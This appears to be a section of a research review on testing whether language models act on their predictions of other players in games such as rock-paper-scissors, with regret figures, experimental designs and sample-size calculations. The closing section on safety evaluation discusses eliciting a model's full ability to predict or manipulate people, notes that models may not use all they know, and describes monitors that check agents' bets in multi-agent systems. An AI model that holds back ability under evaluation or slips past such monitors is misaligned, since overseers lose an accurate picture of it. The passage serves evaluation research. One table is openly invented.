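*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) argues that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken because they test only prediction. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict another player's behavior literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to it functional theory of mind. Researchers can usually assume that a person who predicts a move will also use the prediction, but they show that this assumption fails for language models.

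One study measures adaptation by regret, which is how many more points the best possible response would have earned. In its simplest experiment, a model played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that made the same move every time. The base version of Llama 2 70B predicted that move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97 points a round. Choosing at random would give a regret of 1, and a simple learning program with no language model had a regret of 0.08.

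Riemer and colleagues also used the battle of the sexes and the prisoner's dilemma to cover cooperative and mixed incentives. The table shows their results for another model, Mixtral 8x7B, next to the regret from random choice, assuming the program is equally likely to repeat each move.

| Game | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret from random choice | Mixtral's regret as a share of random |
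|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 96.7% | 0.54 | 1.00 | 54% |
| Battle of the sexes | 97.3% | 2.06 | 4.25 | 48% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 97.8% | 0.95 | 1.75 | 54% |

A difference in regret between games can reflect the size of the payoffs rather than how well a model adapts to the other player. Mixtral's regret was almost four times as high in the battle of the sexes as in rock-paper-scissors, but payoffs go up to 10 in the battle of the sexes and only range from −1 to 1 in rock-paper-scissors. Compared with random choice, Mixtral did about equally badly in all three games. Its predictions were also about equally accurate, but the other player was a program that never changed its move, which is too easy to predict for a difference to appear.

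Even when the researchers gave Llama 3 70B the program's actual next move, its regret was still 0.24 in rock-paper-scissors and 1.34 in the battle of the sexes. The learning program, which had to learn everything itself, had lower regrets of 0.08 and 0.21.

A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 showed the reverse pattern. Its regret in rock-paper-scissors was 0.07, although it predicted the program's move correctly only 64% of the time. If it had played the best response to each prediction, its regret would have been 0.54. The researchers asked for predictions in a separate prompt, so the model may have predicted moves more accurately when it played.

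All these models are old, but newer ones also have trouble acting on what they can report. In Juneja and colleagues' hard household tasks, no model completed any task in all three attempts, but four of the models, including GPT-5.4, correctly answered the questions about other agents' knowledge in all three attempts on 12.5% to 37.5% of the tasks.

### Why prediction still needs its own score

Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction may be enough when people only want insight into what someone will do. The reason to measure prediction separately is stronger when comparing rivals with partners, because regret depends not only on forecasting but also on arithmetic, willingness to cooperate and everything else that affects a choice.

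Riemer and colleagues propose testing whether a game requires adaptation by taking the best response to one player, using it against another, and calculating the average loss. When the players are programs that repeat one move, the loss is 1 point a round in rock-paper-scissors and 4.25 in the battle of the sexes. In the prisoner's dilemma it is zero, because defecting is always the best response to such a program, so Mixtral's regret in that game may reflect a preference for cooperating.

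*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports that a model playing against an opponent that moved at random identified the opponent's strategy 26% of the time but chose the best action 87% of the time. The model could choose well without identifying the strategy because constant defection is safe when the opponent is hard to predict.

A model can also win despite bad forecasts. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) used a chess variant in which each side can secretly move royal status from one piece to another, and capturing the royal piece wins. On every turn, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose a move and stated how likely each enemy piece was to be the royal one. It captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, and only one was. Captures are an unfavorable sample, since a piece left open to capture is less likely to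 be royal. But the model could still win the game after a wrong guess, so its win rate would not have revealed the error.

### A matched design

Hide-and-seek is a good starting point. The model and a program each choose one of two places, and the program tries to match the model's choice. In the cooperative version, the model gains a point when they match and loses one when they don't. In the competitive version, these payoffs are reversed. The program's aim and rules stay the same, much as the partner's aim did in Grueneisen and colleagues' experiment with apes. Researchers should tell the model in the prompt, truthfully, that the program sees past moves but not the model's payoffs, because otherwise the model would have good reason to expect different behavior in the two versions.

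Two games can differ in difficulty even when the partner runs the same program in both. Riemer and colleagues tested the distilled R1 model with tit-for-tat partners, which copy the player's previous move, and its regret was 0.05 in the battle of the sexes and 0.91 in rock-paper-scissors. In the battle of the sexes, the player can repeat its favorite option and let the partner copy it, but in rock-paper-scissors it must keep changing its move to beat its own previous one.

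Researchers should begin with recorded matches. The model would read the same history in the competitive and cooperative versions and forecast the program's next move, so only the model's stated payoffs would differ. Researchers should then run live matches to test how the model uses its forecasts. Recordings cannot replace live matches because, in two of Joshi's configurations, questions about isolated positions overstated performance in the game by 28 and 41 points.

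The wording should vary separately from the payoffs. The table gives invented forecast errors for the four combinations.

| | Prompt says "partner" | Prompt says "opponent" |
|---|---|---|
| Model gains by matching | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Model gains by mismatching | 0.058 | 0.048 |

Changing the word for the other player lowers the error by 0.010, while changing the payoffs lowers it by only 0.002. If an experiment changed both, the error would drop from 0.060 to 0.048, and researchers might attribute the drop to the payoffs. The word "partner" may confuse the model when the other player's loss is its gain, so a further condition should use "the other player" instead. The game should have no familiar name, and the labels of the two places should swap between runs.

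Asking for a forecast can change the move that follows, as social chain-of-thought did. So the model should forecast before choosing in some live matches and only choose in others. Researchers can also put the question to a copy of the conversation, so that the answer never enters the game. *MafiaScope* (2026) does this after every public statement in Mafia. In one batch of 30 games, the players' most confident judgments about roles averaged 90% confidence, but only 61% were right. The players mostly acted on their beliefs, casting 86% of their next votes for their top suspect.

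The forecasts need a proper scoring rule, under which a player does best on average by reporting its true belief. Squared error is one such rule. Suppose the program will choose place 1 with probability 0.7. A forecast of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, while a forecast of 1 has an average penalty of 0.30. If the score were instead the probability given to the place that the program chose, a forecast of 0.7 would average 0.58 and a forecast of 1 would average 0.70, so a player would score better by exaggerating its confidence. Researchers should also report the error from always forecasting 0.5 and from forecasting with a simple count of past moves.

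Another set of matches should include in the prompt the true probability that the program will make each choice. The best response to a forecast is to copy the likelier choice in the cooperative version and avoid it in the competitive one, and one of these may be easier for a model. If payoffs still differ between the two versions when the prompt includes the true probability, forecasting cannot be the cause.

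Supplying a belief does not always help. Sobotka and colleagues decoded beliefs from models' internal activity and put them into the prompt. This changed the models' choices considerably but did not reliably raise their payoffs. Gao and colleagues found that stronger instructions to follow role estimates in Werewolf could fail when the estimates barely distinguished between suspects. The supplied probability should therefore be far enough from 0.5 to matter. A control should supply a probability from a different match, as Xie and colleagues did with beliefs.

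The final tests should use unfamiliar partners and rivals. These could include programs that the researchers did not use when writing the prompts or training the model, programs that change their rule partway through, other language models, and people. A fixed pool of opponents, such as the one the *MINDGAMES* organizers released, would make results from different studies easier to compare.

### How many matches it takes

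Suppose the model names the program's next move correctly 60% of the time in one condition and 55% in the other. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The standard formula, given by Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, puts the number of independent decisions in each condition at

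(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.60 − 0.55)² ≈ 1,530.

Decisions within a match are correlated, because a model that misreads the program early may stay wrong for many rounds. With m decisions per match and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. For 50 decisions per match and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so each condition needs about 5,300 decisions, or 106 matches.

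The number of matches needed depends heavily on the correlation between decisions in the same match. Each condition would need 31 matches if the correlation were zero and 331 if it were 0.20. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20. That range comes from groups of people such as school classes, so researchers should estimate the correlation for their own game in a pilot. Longer matches help little, since even with 200 decisions per match and a correlation of 0.05, each condition would still need 84 matches.

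With four combinations of payoff and wording, 53 matches per combination, or 212 in total, would be enough to detect a five-point effect of either payoff or wording. Each combination needs 53 matches rather than 106 because every match counts toward both comparisons. Testing whether the payoff effect depends on the wording would take about four times as many matches to detect a difference of the same size.

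Pairing can reduce the number of matches needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing scores question by question when two models answer the same questions. The same method works when one model reads the same recorded match in two conditions. If the model's accuracy on a match in one condition correlates at 0.5 with its accuracy on that match in the other, pairing halves the number needed to 53 recorded matches, each used in both conditions.

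Researchers who ignore the links between decisions will be overconfident in their results. In the example with 50 decisions per match, their standard error would be 46% too small. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

Many of the comparisons in earlier sections used far fewer games. The Avalon experiments with GRAIL, for example, used 20 on each side. A study of that size can reliably detect only win-rate gaps of about 40 percentage points or more, such as 30% against 70%.

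### What safety evaluators should add

Evaluators estimating the upper limit of a model's ability to predict or manipulate people should include competitive conditions, because some models may use more of their ability when misreading a rival lowers their score. Competition has shown no general advantage, so evaluators should also run the cooperative version and take the higher result. They should then repeat the higher-scoring condition in new matches, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly luck.

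Researchers should try prompts that ask for a forecast before each choice. A poor answer does not prove that a model lacks the ability, because a model can hold more accurate information than it reports, as Sobotka and colleagues found.

To find out whether a model will be a useful partner, evaluators should test it under cooperative conditions rather than rely on a high score against rivals. The partner should lack information the model has, so that the model must notice what is missing and provide it. Evaluators should also record why a team failed, because more training in perspective-taking would not fix a broken tool or an unwillingness to help. *ToMAS* (2026) separates failures to reason about what a partner knows from faults in tools and communication protocols, and notes that capable models sometimes coordinate poorly even when helping has no downside for them.

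Forecasts remain useful after a company deploys a team of agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests having agents place explicit bets on what other agents will do next and having a separate monitor compare those bets with what happens. Given the gap that Riemer and colleagues found, the monitor should also check whether an agent changes its own plan when it expects a partner to fail.
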